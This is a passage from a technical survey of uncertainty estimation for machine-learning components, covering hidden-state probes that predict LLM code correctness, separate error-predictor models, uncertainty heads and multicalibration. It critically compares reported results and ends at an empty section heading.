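Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. The model solved 40% of them at the first attempt. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

Di Cicco split the tasks into 80% for training and 20% for testing, in 50 different ways, and chose the layer using only the training tasks in each split. The probe's average AUROC was 0.881. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so he also trained a baseline on prompt length alone, which reached 0.657. He then used a straight-line fit to predict each number in the hidden state from prompt length, and subtracted the prediction. The probe still reached 0.842, so length explains only a small part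 of its success.

The paper gives an interval of ±0.008 for the AUROC, but this is the uncertainty in the average over splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, the uncertainty is roughly ±0.03. Prompt length is also just one indicator of difficulty. LiveCodeBench grades its tasks as easy, medium or hard, and a baseline that used these grades would have been a stronger test.

In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) tested four models of up to 32 billion parameters on 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks, with ten programs per task. All programs for a task stayed in the same data split. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the last token of the code had an AUROC of 0.903. A probe on the first token of the response had an AUROC of 0.863, so much of the signal was present before the model had written the program. This early signal probably reflects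 the difficulty of the task, which is useful for deciding which tasks to give a model but not for choosing among ten programs for the same task.

The probes did much worse on BigCodeBench, whose tasks require using software libraries. With short instructions, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.64 and 0.73. Some estimates there were worse than a constant estimate equal to the average failure rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, for example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.64 had a Brier score 3% higher than the constant's.

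Klassert also reports F1 scores for predicted successes. The highest on LiveCodeBench was 0.96, for Nemotron-3-Nano, but predicting success every time would score about 0.93 because 87.5% of that model's labelled programs were correct.

### Finding the faulty line

A developer who learns that a program is probably wrong still has to find the error. To label individual lines, Klassert had another model repair each faulty program with as few changes as possible, and kept only the repairs that passed the tests. Klassert counted a token as faulty if it differed between the two versions, and a line as faulty if it contained such a token. The labels matched the location of the error in nearly 90% of 100 manually checked cases.

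For Qwen3-Coder, 13.5% of the lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs were faulty. The best simple probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an F1 score of only 0.26 for faulty lines, compared with about 0.24 for marking every line as faulty. Adjusting the threshold raised the probe's F1 score to 0.32.

Ranking the lines of a program already known to be wrong worked better. Klassert scored each token and gave each line the score of its most suspicious token. One of the top three lines was faulty in 81% of Qwen3-Coder's programs, compared with 59% for a random order. For GPT-OSS-20B, whose faulty programs contained fewer faulty lines, the figures were 71% and 38%. A system could use one probe to select suspicious programs and another to suggest which lines a developer should check first.

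### A comparison with fitted entropy

Many studies compare a probe only with weak baselines, such as the words of the prompt. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, also compared their probe with a classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Their probe predicts whether the model's confidence in the correct answer depends on an irrelevant detail, not whether an answer is correct.

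They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in such a detail. One family asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly every time, but the probability it assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. The researchers labelled a family as sensitive if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65 (0.5 on a natural logarithmic scale). Half of the 140 families labelled for this model were sensitive.

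On 135 families, a probe at layer 18 of 28 had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for fitted entropy and 0.651 for the words of the prompt. The 95% interval for the difference between the probe and entropy ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so either could be better. Confirming a difference of 0.033 would take about ten times as many families. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because the researchers reported the best of 28 layers without correcting for that choice.

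Results on other measures were mixed. The probe had the better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), but entropy had the lower calibration error. With false alarms on 10% of stable families, entropy missed 64% of the sensitive families and the probe missed 71%. A team that already records token probabilities should therefore fit a classifier to them before it invests in access to hidden states.

### What a probe may learn instead of uncertainty

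The main objection to activation probes is that they learn features of the data set that happen to correlate with errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one way this happens. Researchers often combine easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training data end, so the questions the model gets wrong are almost the same as the questions about recent events.

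A probe that detects only whether the question mentions a recent year can have a high AUROC on the combined questions, just like an estimator whose only input is the task. To correct for this, the paper adds obscure old facts that the model gets wrong and tests the probe on old questions alone. It also fits a baseline to features of the prompt, such as year, subject, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's advantage over that baseline as evidence of information inside the model.

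A probe has to be compared with a strong enough baseline. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict correctness, and that a linear classifier understates how well they predict it. In Di Cicco's study, however, three nonlinear models of prompt length did no better than the linear one.

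Difficulty is a legitimate reason for uncertainty, and hidden states contain a lot of information about it. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe estimated the difficulty of questions substantially better than a regression on entropy alone. But developers who want to compare several answers to one question need a signal other than difficulty. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) includes a method for this. For each problem with both a passing and a failing program, it subtracts one program's hidden state from the other's, which cancels much of what the two have in common. It then scores programs along the direction in which these differences vary most.

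### Why probes transfer poorly

A probe can also fail on a new task because the direction associated with errors has changed. Suppose the hidden states of correct and failed outputs form two round clouds, and a probe along the line between their centres has an AUROC of 0.90. In a new task, the clouds are just as far apart, but the line between them has turned by 60 degrees. The old probe's AUROC falls to 0.74, and it would fall to 0.5 if the line had turned by 90 degrees. A probe fitted to the new task would reach 0.90 again.

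*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found this pattern for long answers. Correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the probe's training data came from the same data set, but the separation largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Linear probes fitted to each data set still worked well, so the activations still contained the information. The paper also found that the size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers measure correctness. Mishra and colleagues found that the directions for two types of irrelevant detail were almost at right angles. When they held out whole areas of physics, they could not establish that the probe worked on those areas.

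Klassert's probes lost less performance on data unlike their training data. Probes trained on BigCodeBench with short instructions had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, 0.08 to 0.13 below probes trained on LiveCodeBench itself. Leaving one type of software library at a time out of training lowered AUROC by about 0.02 or less on average. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from whichever of six token positions scored best on the test data.

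### Adding features that carry over

One remedy is to give the probe input features that mean the same thing in every task. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained random forests on the 4,096 values in a middle-layer hidden state, then added four or five features of the output. For multiple-choice questions, these were the probabilities of the four options, sorted by size, and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and maximum of token entropy and of negative log-probability.

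The table shows some of the AUROCs. MMLU contains exam questions, RACE and SQuAD test reading comprehension, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and SWAG and Winogrande test common sense.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama2-7B, hidden state | Llama2-7B, with output features | Mistral-7B, hidden state | Mistral-7B, with output features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | RACE | 0.746 | – | 0.786 | – |
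| MMLU | RACE | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| SWAG | RACE | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.640 | 0.676 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.514 | 0.649 | 0.669 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.796 | – | 0.820 | – |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.780 |
| Winogrande | TriviaQA | 0.565 | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.609 |

The added features raised the AUROC in 32 of 36 transfers. For Llama2-7B, they recovered most of the loss between SQuAD and TriviaQA, but transfers from common-sense tasks remained weak. Calibration did not improve along with ranking. In the SQuAD transfer, the calibration error rose from 0.08 to 0.15, so the probe would need recalibrating on the new task. The table has no column for the output features alone, so it doesn't show how much the hidden states contributed.

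A few output features can have little effect when added to thousands of hidden-state numbers, so Ha and Vo kept only the 300 numbers most closely correlated with correctness. They expected the output features to help most with these 300, less with the full layer and least with five layers. This order held in 24 of 36 transfers. Where it did not, the random forest had often given some of the output features little weight.

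*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) similarly finds that raw hidden states work well on the task they come from, even with a linear probe and few labels, but that more structured features are more robust on other tasks.

### Inducing uncertainty when a model rarely errs

A probe also needs examples of failure. If a model answers 99% of the available questions correctly, 1,000 questions contain only ten failures, and a probe can be 99% accurate by predicting success every time. Writing harder questions is expensive. Hager and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000.

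They therefore weakened the model on purpose, trained a probe on the weakened model's hidden states and errors, and then applied the probe to the original model. They weakened it either with dropout in the attention layers, which adds random noise, or with unlearning, which changes the weights to make the correct answers to selected questions less likely. Both methods keep the weakened model similar to the original, so a direction learned on one may also work on the other.

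The researchers trained the probes on 1,000 easy questions, which all three of their models answered with over 90% accuracy. They chose the amount of dropout or unlearning using only easy questions, picking the setting at which the probe's estimates varied most. They then tested the probes on GPQA and on science questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

The largest improvement was for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, with a probe applied before the answer. The model got 25% of the questions right, but the ordinary probe rated nearly every answer as correct, so the probe's calibration error was 0.73. Dropout reduced this to 0.28. Across 12 combinations of model, test and token position, dropout improved the Brier score in 11 and unlearning in 10. Neither method reliably improved ranking. Dropout lowered the AUROC in six of the 12 combinations, and unlearning raised it in only four.

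The resulting estimates are still poor. In ten of the 12 combinations, always predicting the model's true failure rate on the test would have given a better Brier score than either method, although developers without hard questions would not know that rate. Dropout can also make a probe too cautious on easy questions. For Phi-4, which answered 98% of a set of school science questions correctly, dropout raised the calibration error of the probe after the answer from 0.01 to 0.18. Unlearning raised it only to 0.014, so unlearning may suit a system that mostly receives easy questions.

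### Why more information need not give a better probe

Liang and colleagues give a general argument for looking inside the model. They distinguish four points from which an estimator can take its input: the updates that each component adds to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution of sampled answers over meanings. Each determines the next, and each step discards information. Adding up the updates discards the record of which component made each one. Converting the hidden state into token probabilities discards the vector's length, because the model first scales the vector to a standard size. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

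The best possible estimator on hidden states is at least as good as the best on token probabilities, because it can calculate those probabilities from the hidden state. It can also distinguish two hidden states that an estimator using only the probabilities cannot, if both give the same probabilities but only one belongs to a wrong answer.

In practice, however, developers use a certain type of estimator fitted to a limited number of labels, not the best possible one. Liang and colleagues note that the amount of usable information depends on the type of estimator. A linear probe, for example, cannot calculate entropy exactly, because entropy is not a linear function of the hidden state. In the physics study, the probe had to fit 3,584 weights to 134 families, while a logistic regression on entropy needs only one weight and a constant. Under these conditions, an estimator that uses a few well-chosen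 numbers can easily outperform one that uses thousands of raw activations.

Klassert's sequential probes illustrate the same problem. They use an LSTM, a network that handles a sequence step by step, to process the hidden states of all tokens from the start of the code to the end of the response. The table compares their AUROCs with those of the best single-token probe.

| Model | LiveCodeBench, one token | LiveCodeBench, sequence | BigCodeBench, one token | BigCodeBench, sequence |
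|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.903 | 0.890 | 0.684 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.861 | 0.851 | 0.653 | 0.652 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.891 | 0.785 | 0.641 | 0.642 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.731 | 0.724 |

Although the sequence includes the last token of the code, it gave a better result in only one of eight comparisons, by 0.001. Klassert suggests that neighbouring hidden states mostly repeat each other, so the extra ones add more noise than information. Keeping only the tokens at the ends of lines helped in three of the eight comparisons. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, keeping only tokens with high entropy made the sequential probe worse.

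Liang and colleagues measured how much each observation point adds. They started with features from 20 sampled answers and added token probabilities, then hidden states, then component updates. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. PopQA is another set of factual questions.

| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
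| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Hidden states raised the score by up to 0.036 for this model, but by at most 0.008 for the other two models tested. On PopQA, adding the component updates lowered the score slightly. Hidden states helped most on answers the model gave with high confidence, where token probabilities are least useful for finding errors.

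## Separate models trained to predict errors

A small linear probe can use only what the component already represents internally. An error predictor, as a separate model or a large added module, can learn its own representation of the input. For example, it might learn to detect stickers on traffic signs even if they barely affect the recogniser's internal values. An uncertainty wrapper also works from outside the component, but its developers must choose the conditions it measures. If they didn't think of stickers, a sign with a sticker gets the same estimate as a clean one. However, an error predictor needs more labelled failures, and its estimates are harder to explain than those reached by following a path through a decision tree.

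### Collecting labels and training the predictor

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the component on cases outside its training data.
2. Label each output as correct or failed, or record its loss, a number that measures how wrong it is.
3. Train the second model to predict this label from the input, the output or both.
4. Calibrate its estimates on new cases, and test them on others.

Calibration matters because developers often train the predictor on a higher proportion of failures than occurs in practice, which can make it overestimate the chance of failure. They do this so that it cannot do well by always predicting success. If half the training outputs are failures but only 2% of outputs fail in practice, developers can correct the estimates by multiplying the predicted odds of failure by 0.02/0.98. A prediction of 50% then becomes 2%, and one of 90% becomes about 16%.

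Labels from the component's own training data would make its errors look too rare or too small. Scheinker (2026) found in *Round-Trip Consistency* that the errors of a neural network that simulates turbulent flow were 4.8 times as large on new data as on its training data.

Developers who have no cases to spare can divide the training data into, say, five parts. They train a copy of the component on four parts, record its errors on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been left out once. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain et al., 2021) describes a version of this method. The copies have less training data than the component, so they will probably make somewhat more errors.

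An error predictor has few failures to learn from when the component is accurate. At an error rate of 2%, 10,000 labelled cases contain about 200 failures. At 0.1% they contain about ten, and collecting 200 would take about 200,000 labelled cases.

When a classifier rarely fails, its training data can be better than held-out data for training an error predictor. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) compared training an error predictor on the classifier's own training images with training it on a held-out 10% of the images. The training images gave better results in five of six tests. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 57% with training images and 33% with held-out ones. The classifier was so accurate on both sets that the small held-out set contained no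 more errors than the training set. The exception was CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, where the held-out images gave slightly better results. The classifier's accuracy there was 96% on the training images and 66% on the held-out ones. These scores measure only how well the predictor ranks errors above correct answers, so its estimates would still need calibration on new images.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

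Corbière and colleagues' predictor, ConfidNet, could learn from training images partly because its target is more detailed than "correct" or "wrong". The target is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. Suppose the recogniser gives a 60 km/h sign a 55% probability of being an 80 km/h sign and a 30% probability of being a 60 km/h sign. The largest softmax score is 55%, but ConfidNet's target is 30%.

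A true-class probability above 50% means the classification is correct, since no other class can have a higher probability. With *K* classes, a value below 1/*K* means the classification is wrong, since some other class must have a higher one. Values in between can occur with correct or wrong classifications. The target also distinguishes between correct outputs. A correct reading with a probability of 60% was closer to failing than one with 99.9%, so the predictor can also learn from cases without errors.

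ConfidNet has five layers of its own on top of the classifier's last internal features. The researchers first trained these layers with the classifier fixed, then also adjusted a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, so the classifier's answers stayed the same. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, and the AUROC.

| Data | Area, softmax | Area, dropout sampling | Area, ConfidNet | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet |
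|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 37.7% | 38.2% | 57.4% | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| House numbers | 48.2% | 43.9% | 50.7% | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 46.4% | 49.9% | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Road scenes, by pixel | 48.5% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 0.844 | 0.850 |

ConfidNet was better throughout, but by a large margin only on the digits. Training it on plain right-or-wrong labels lowered the area on CIFAR-10 from 49.9% to 48.0%, so the more detailed target accounts for part of the gain. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) reports that adding layers did not help, which suggests the predictor lacked information rather than capacity. ConfidNet's output also needs calibration, because a predicted true-class probability of 40% does not mean 60% of outputs with that score are wrong.

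### Predicting the size of an error

When the component estimates a number, the predictor can learn the size of the error. Part of that error may be noise that no model could remove. Lahlou and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the noise, *a*(*x*), from the predicted error, *e*(*x*):

*u*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) − *a*(*x*).

Suppose the predicted squared error of a distance estimate is 9 m², of which 4 m² comes from noise in the reference measurements. The remaining 5 m² is epistemic, so more data or a better model might remove it. Developers can estimate the noise by repeating measurements on the same input, as biologists do with laboratory tests. They can then use the epistemic part to decide where to collect more data. A system should use the total to estimate how wrong an output may be.

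This method can detect errors that all members of an ensemble share, because those errors still appear in the labels. Lahlou and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that also received photographs of house numbers, for which it had no class. They trained copies of the classifier with some classes left out so that the predictor could learn from unfamiliar images. The predictor's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the classifier's loss on the house numbers, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble. Both distinguished house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.933.

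In this test, the predictor's inputs were the variance from another uncertainty method and a measure of how common an image was in training. Such inputs also help when developers retrain the component, because its error on a case usually shrinks once it has learned from that case, and the old error label is then out of date.

Scheinker predicted the size of a neural network's errors in simulating magnetised fluids. The network calculates the fluid's state step by step, so errors accumulate. He trained it to run both forward and backward in time, then ran it forward and back again and measured how far the result was from the starting point. He used a small statistical model, fitted on runs with known errors, to convert this distance into a predicted error.

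In 50 new simulations, the actual error was within a factor of 1.14 of the prediction at 68% of the points tested. The factor was 1.41 for a model given only the number of steps. Rejecting the 20% of results with the highest predicted error lowered the average error by 15%, while rejecting the longest runs lowered it by 5%.

The method also worked on the one vortex of an unfamiliar type. After five steps, the network was wrong about this vortex, yet its repeated samples agreed more closely than in any of the 50 ordinary simulations. The round-trip distance, however, was larger than in any of the 50. The method can fail if the forward and backward errors cancel. In the simulations of turbulent flow, it added little to predictions based on the number of steps alone.

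### Predictors that see only the input

A black-box error predictor needs no access to the component's internal values. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) trains one that receives only the image and predicts whether the component will classify it correctly. A system could use this prediction to avoid running the component on images it would probably misclassify.

One test of MetaErr used a deliberately weak image classifier, which was right on 64.08% of CIFAR-10 images, and a different network as the error predictor. On the 80% of images with the lowest predicted risk, the classifier's accuracy was 78.8% when softmax scores were used to select the images, 80.1% with MetaErr and 81.1% with both combined.

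These figures cannot all be right. If 64.08% of all classifications are correct, accuracy on any 80% of the images can be at most 64.08/80, or 80.1%. MetaErr's ranking would therefore have to be almost perfect, and the combined result is impossible on the same test images. The results on CIFAR-100 and the house numbers have the same problem. The design is reasonable, but these results are not reliable evidence that it works.

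### Uncertainty heads for language models

A language model's answer can contain many claims, and a user needs to know which are doubtful. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) built an uncertainty head, a network of about 10 million parameters that is added to an unchanged language model and estimates the risk that each claim is wrong.

For each token, the head uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly earlier tokens influence the current one. Attention weights for two to five preceding tokens were enough. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, processes these inputs together with a marker for the tokens that belong to the claim. The head then averages the results over those tokens and classifies the claim.

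To create the labels, the researchers asked the model to write texts such as biographies. GPT-4o then split the texts into claims and labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. *Gaokerena* (2026), which reuses the design for small Persian medical models, explains that training ignores tokens outside any claim, such as punctuation and headings.

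The researchers trained a head for Mistral 7B on biographies only. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for unsupported claims.

| Topic | Random order | Best untrained measure | Predictor on hidden states | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

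Another head, for Gemma 2 9B, was trained only on English biographies but also outperformed untrained measures on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. For Mistral 7B, a head that took attention weights and token probabilities as input scored 0.64 on biographies in validation, compared with 0.58 for one that took hidden states. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, probably because hidden states contain so much information about the topic.

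The head for Mistral 7B added 5% to the time needed to generate and score text, not counting the time to split it into claims. GPT-4o also labelled the test claims, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, including any systematic errors in them. Shelmanov and colleagues measured only how well the head ranked claims, so developers would still have to calibrate its estimates.

### Learning from the records of many models

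An assessor predicts from the task alone whether a model will succeed, while other predictors also use the model's answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained both kinds by fine-tuning language models on records of which questions a model had answered correctly.

The first experiment tested whether a model can predict its own success better than other models can. On exam questions from MMLU, Llama3-70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B reached 78.2% on the same task. This is weak evidence, because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging both models. It also answers more of the questions correctly (83.5%), so knowing the subject seems to matter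 more than being the model that gave the answer.

The researchers then trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. This helps with the shortage of failures, since weaker models may fail on questions that the best model gets right.

| Predictor | AUROC, Llama3.1-8B | ECE, Llama3.1-8B | AUROC, Gemma3-27B | ECE, Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, no training | 0.807 | 0.219 | 0.707 | 0.197 |
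| Trained on the model's own record | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

The shared predictor had eight times as many training examples as each single-model predictor, which may explain part of its advantage. For Qwen3-32B, a model missing from its training data, the shared predictor's estimates had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own. The predictor transferred less well to a different set of questions, where Xiao and colleagues had to recalibrate it with 5% of the new data to match the calibration of a predictor trained on those questions.

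### Ambiguous questions

Many error predictors for language models use measures of how much the model's answers vary. If a question has several valid answers, variation is a poor sign of error. For example, 256 and 21 are both valid answers to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", because the game has 256 levels in total but its difficulty stops rising after level 21.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) studied this effect with six uncertainty measures. The error rate rose steeply with uncertainty on clear questions, but was similar at low and high uncertainty on ambiguous ones. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the Pac-Man answer, which was correct, a 74% risk of error.

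To correct for this, the researchers trained a separate model to estimate the probability *â* that a question is ambiguous. They also trained one error predictor for clear questions and another for ambiguous ones, and combined their scores:

score = (1 − *â*) × score_clear + *â* × score_ambiguous.

The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B (higher is better). AmbigQA contains many ambiguous questions, while TriviaQA is mostly unambiguous.

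| Data and measure | Without ambiguity | With estimated ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Ambiguity helped much less when the predictor already had all six measures. Estimated ambiguity often worked better than the labels, which is surprising because the estimates were not very accurate (AUROC 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA). Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the ambiguity model may also have learned to recognise questions that are simply hard. The researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used for these results, so the figures are probably somewhat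 optimistic.

### When a second model can know more than the first

A component that outputs probabilities already provides an estimate of its own loss. If it gives a sign a probability *p* of being a stop sign, and that probability is correct, its expected squared loss is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09 for a probability of 90%. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second model can improve on this self-estimate.

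Suppose the recogniser gives each of 1,000 images a 90% probability of showing a stop sign. Half were taken through a clean lens and half through a dirty one. Overall, 90% do show stop signs, so the recogniser looks well calibrated.

| Lens | Share of stop signs | Self-estimated loss | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | 0.09 | 0.026 |
| Dirty | 82% | 0.09 | 0.154 |

A second model that detects dirt can predict the loss better than the recogniser's self-estimate. But the same information would improve the recogniser. If developers change the recogniser's probabilities to 98% and 82%, its average loss falls from 0.090 to 0.084. Its self-estimates become 0.020 and 0.148, which match the actual losses, so detecting dirt no longer gives the second model an advantage.

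Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds generally for components that choose between two classes. With *y* equal to 1 for a stop sign and 0 otherwise, the difference between the actual loss and the self-estimate is

(*y* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*).

To predict this difference, the second model has to find inputs for which *y* − *p* is not zero on average, which means a group on which the component is miscalibrated. A component without such groups is multicalibrated, always relative to the groups that a chosen type of model can distinguish. The second model's advantage is the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error in predicting the loss. The theorem limits the multicalibration error from both sides:

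½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage).

The advantage on the right also covers mixtures of the second model's prediction and the self-estimate. Predicting the loss better than the component does is therefore about as hard as finding groups on which the component is miscalibrated. The exception is at *p* = 0.5, where the squared loss is always 0.25, so the second model can't improve on the self-estimate even if every image given that probability shows a stop sign.

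Experiments on bank marketing and credit default data agreed with the theorem. Second models had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated components, such as naive Bayes classifiers, but almost none over well-calibrated ones, such as random forests. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to right-or-wrong labels and connects it to how far the order in which a classifier refuses inputs is from ideal.

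However, a component with no access to the lens condition may be calibrated on every group it can distinguish in its own inputs and still be miscalibrated on groups defined by other information. In an example from Gollakota and colleagues, a hospital that has the patient's medical history as well as the X-ray can predict a screening model's errors better than the model can. For the sign recogniser, the extra information could come from a rain sensor or a map.

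A second model can also be useful without extra inputs. The theorem implies that developers could improve the component instead, but a company that bought the component from a supplier may be unable to retrain it. Some components also don't estimate their own uncertainty. Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images, has an added module that predicts how well each outline overlaps the true one.

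### Errors that both models share

A second language model can judge whether an answer is correct, but it will tend to approve errors it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

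Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered questions about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote does not show which one.

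The overlap in errors varies greatly between pairs of models, so developers should measure it before choosing a checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. On difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2% to 47% across four pairs of models.

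Training an error predictor on failure labels can partly overcome errors it shares with the model it checks. An error predictor that would also answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle can still learn from labelled examples that answers to such puzzles are often wrong, even if it can't solve them. This works only if the labels are right. If a language model with the same misconception labels the examples, it will mark "10 cents" as correct, and the error predictor will learn to rate that answer as correct.

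## Choosing and combining estimators

No single type of estimator covers all sources of uncertainty, so developers usually need more than one. Their choice depends largely on practical limits, such as how much of the component a supplier lets them inspect and how many labelled failures they have.

### A procedure for choosing

Five questions narrow the choice:

1. **Which sources of uncertainty matter?** Developers list the ways the component could fail in use and assign each to model fit, input quality or scope compliance. They can leave out a source that cannot occur. For example, the blood-cell wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* had no scope check, because all samples came from the intended scope. For wider use, the researchers suggest checking the patient's age and gender or looking for unusual marker intensities.
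2. **What access to the component exists?** A team that is still designing a network can build in any kind of estimate. Once the network is finished, the team can only add something before or after it, or read its internal values if the supplier allows that.
3. **How many labelled failures are there?** The number of failures matters more than the number of cases. Ten failures may be enough to adjust one temperature, but not to train a separate network.
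4. **How much delay and computation can the system afford?** A limit of a few milliseconds usually rules out repeated sampling.
5. **What does the decision need?** A ranking is enough to choose which outputs a person should check. A rule such as "decline if the risk exceeds 10%" needs a calibrated probability, and a safety argument needs an upper bound with a stated confidence.

The table compares the four forms on these points, with the two kinds of probe listed separately. The amounts of data are rough guides.

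| Form | Access needed | Labelled data needed | Added delay | What it provides | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition probe | None | None for an alarm | Almost none, or the length of a window of inputs | Alarm | Errors on familiar inputs |
| Activation probe | Internal values | Hundreds of outputs, including many failures | Almost none | Ranking, or a probability after calibration | Errors on new tasks |
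| Statistical error model | Outputs only | Hundreds of outputs in each group of conditions | Almost none | Upper bound for each group | Differences within a group |
| Built-in uncertainty | From text output to full control of training | None for a ranking, a calibration set for a probability | None to many passes | Ranking, or a probability after calibration | Errors that all samples or networks share |
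| Error predictor | Outputs, sometimes internal values | Hundreds to thousands of failures | One pass through a second model | Ranking, or a probability after calibration | Failures unlike the labelled ones |

Developers can also turn a ranking into bounds. They sort the outputs into groups by score and calculate an upper bound for each group from a calibration set.

### An earlier framework and later evidence

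Sicking and colleagues published a more detailed procedure for neural networks in 2022. Its steps are to turn requirements written in ordinary language into measurable criteria, select a method, plan the tests and run them. Each quantitative criterion specifies the data it applies to, a measure of quality and a threshold. For the sign recogniser, one criterion might be that overconfidence on images taken in rain or darkness stays below 0.0001.

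In the framework, an estimator that only records data for later improvement should be accurate on average, while one that can make a car brake may overestimate the risk slightly to leave a safety margin. The estimator also usually has to work under a wider range of conditions than the component, because it must recognise when the component has left its scope.

Later results weaken some of the framework's advice on methods. Sicking and colleagues saw an advantage in ensembles and some forms of dropout sampling because these separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty without extra computation. Mucsányi and colleagues' tests on ImageNet cast doubt on that separation and on whether methods that need more computation rank errors better. Developers can therefore start with the method that meets their requirements with the least computation.

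The framework also concentrates on estimators for neural networks that developers can modify. Jöckel and colleagues' comparison of wrappers and conformal prediction covers methods that work from outside the model. A built-in method can also change how often the component fails. For example, dropout reduces a network's capacity and an ensemble increases it. Developers should therefore compare the component's accuracy with and without the estimator.

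### The procedure applied to the sign recogniser

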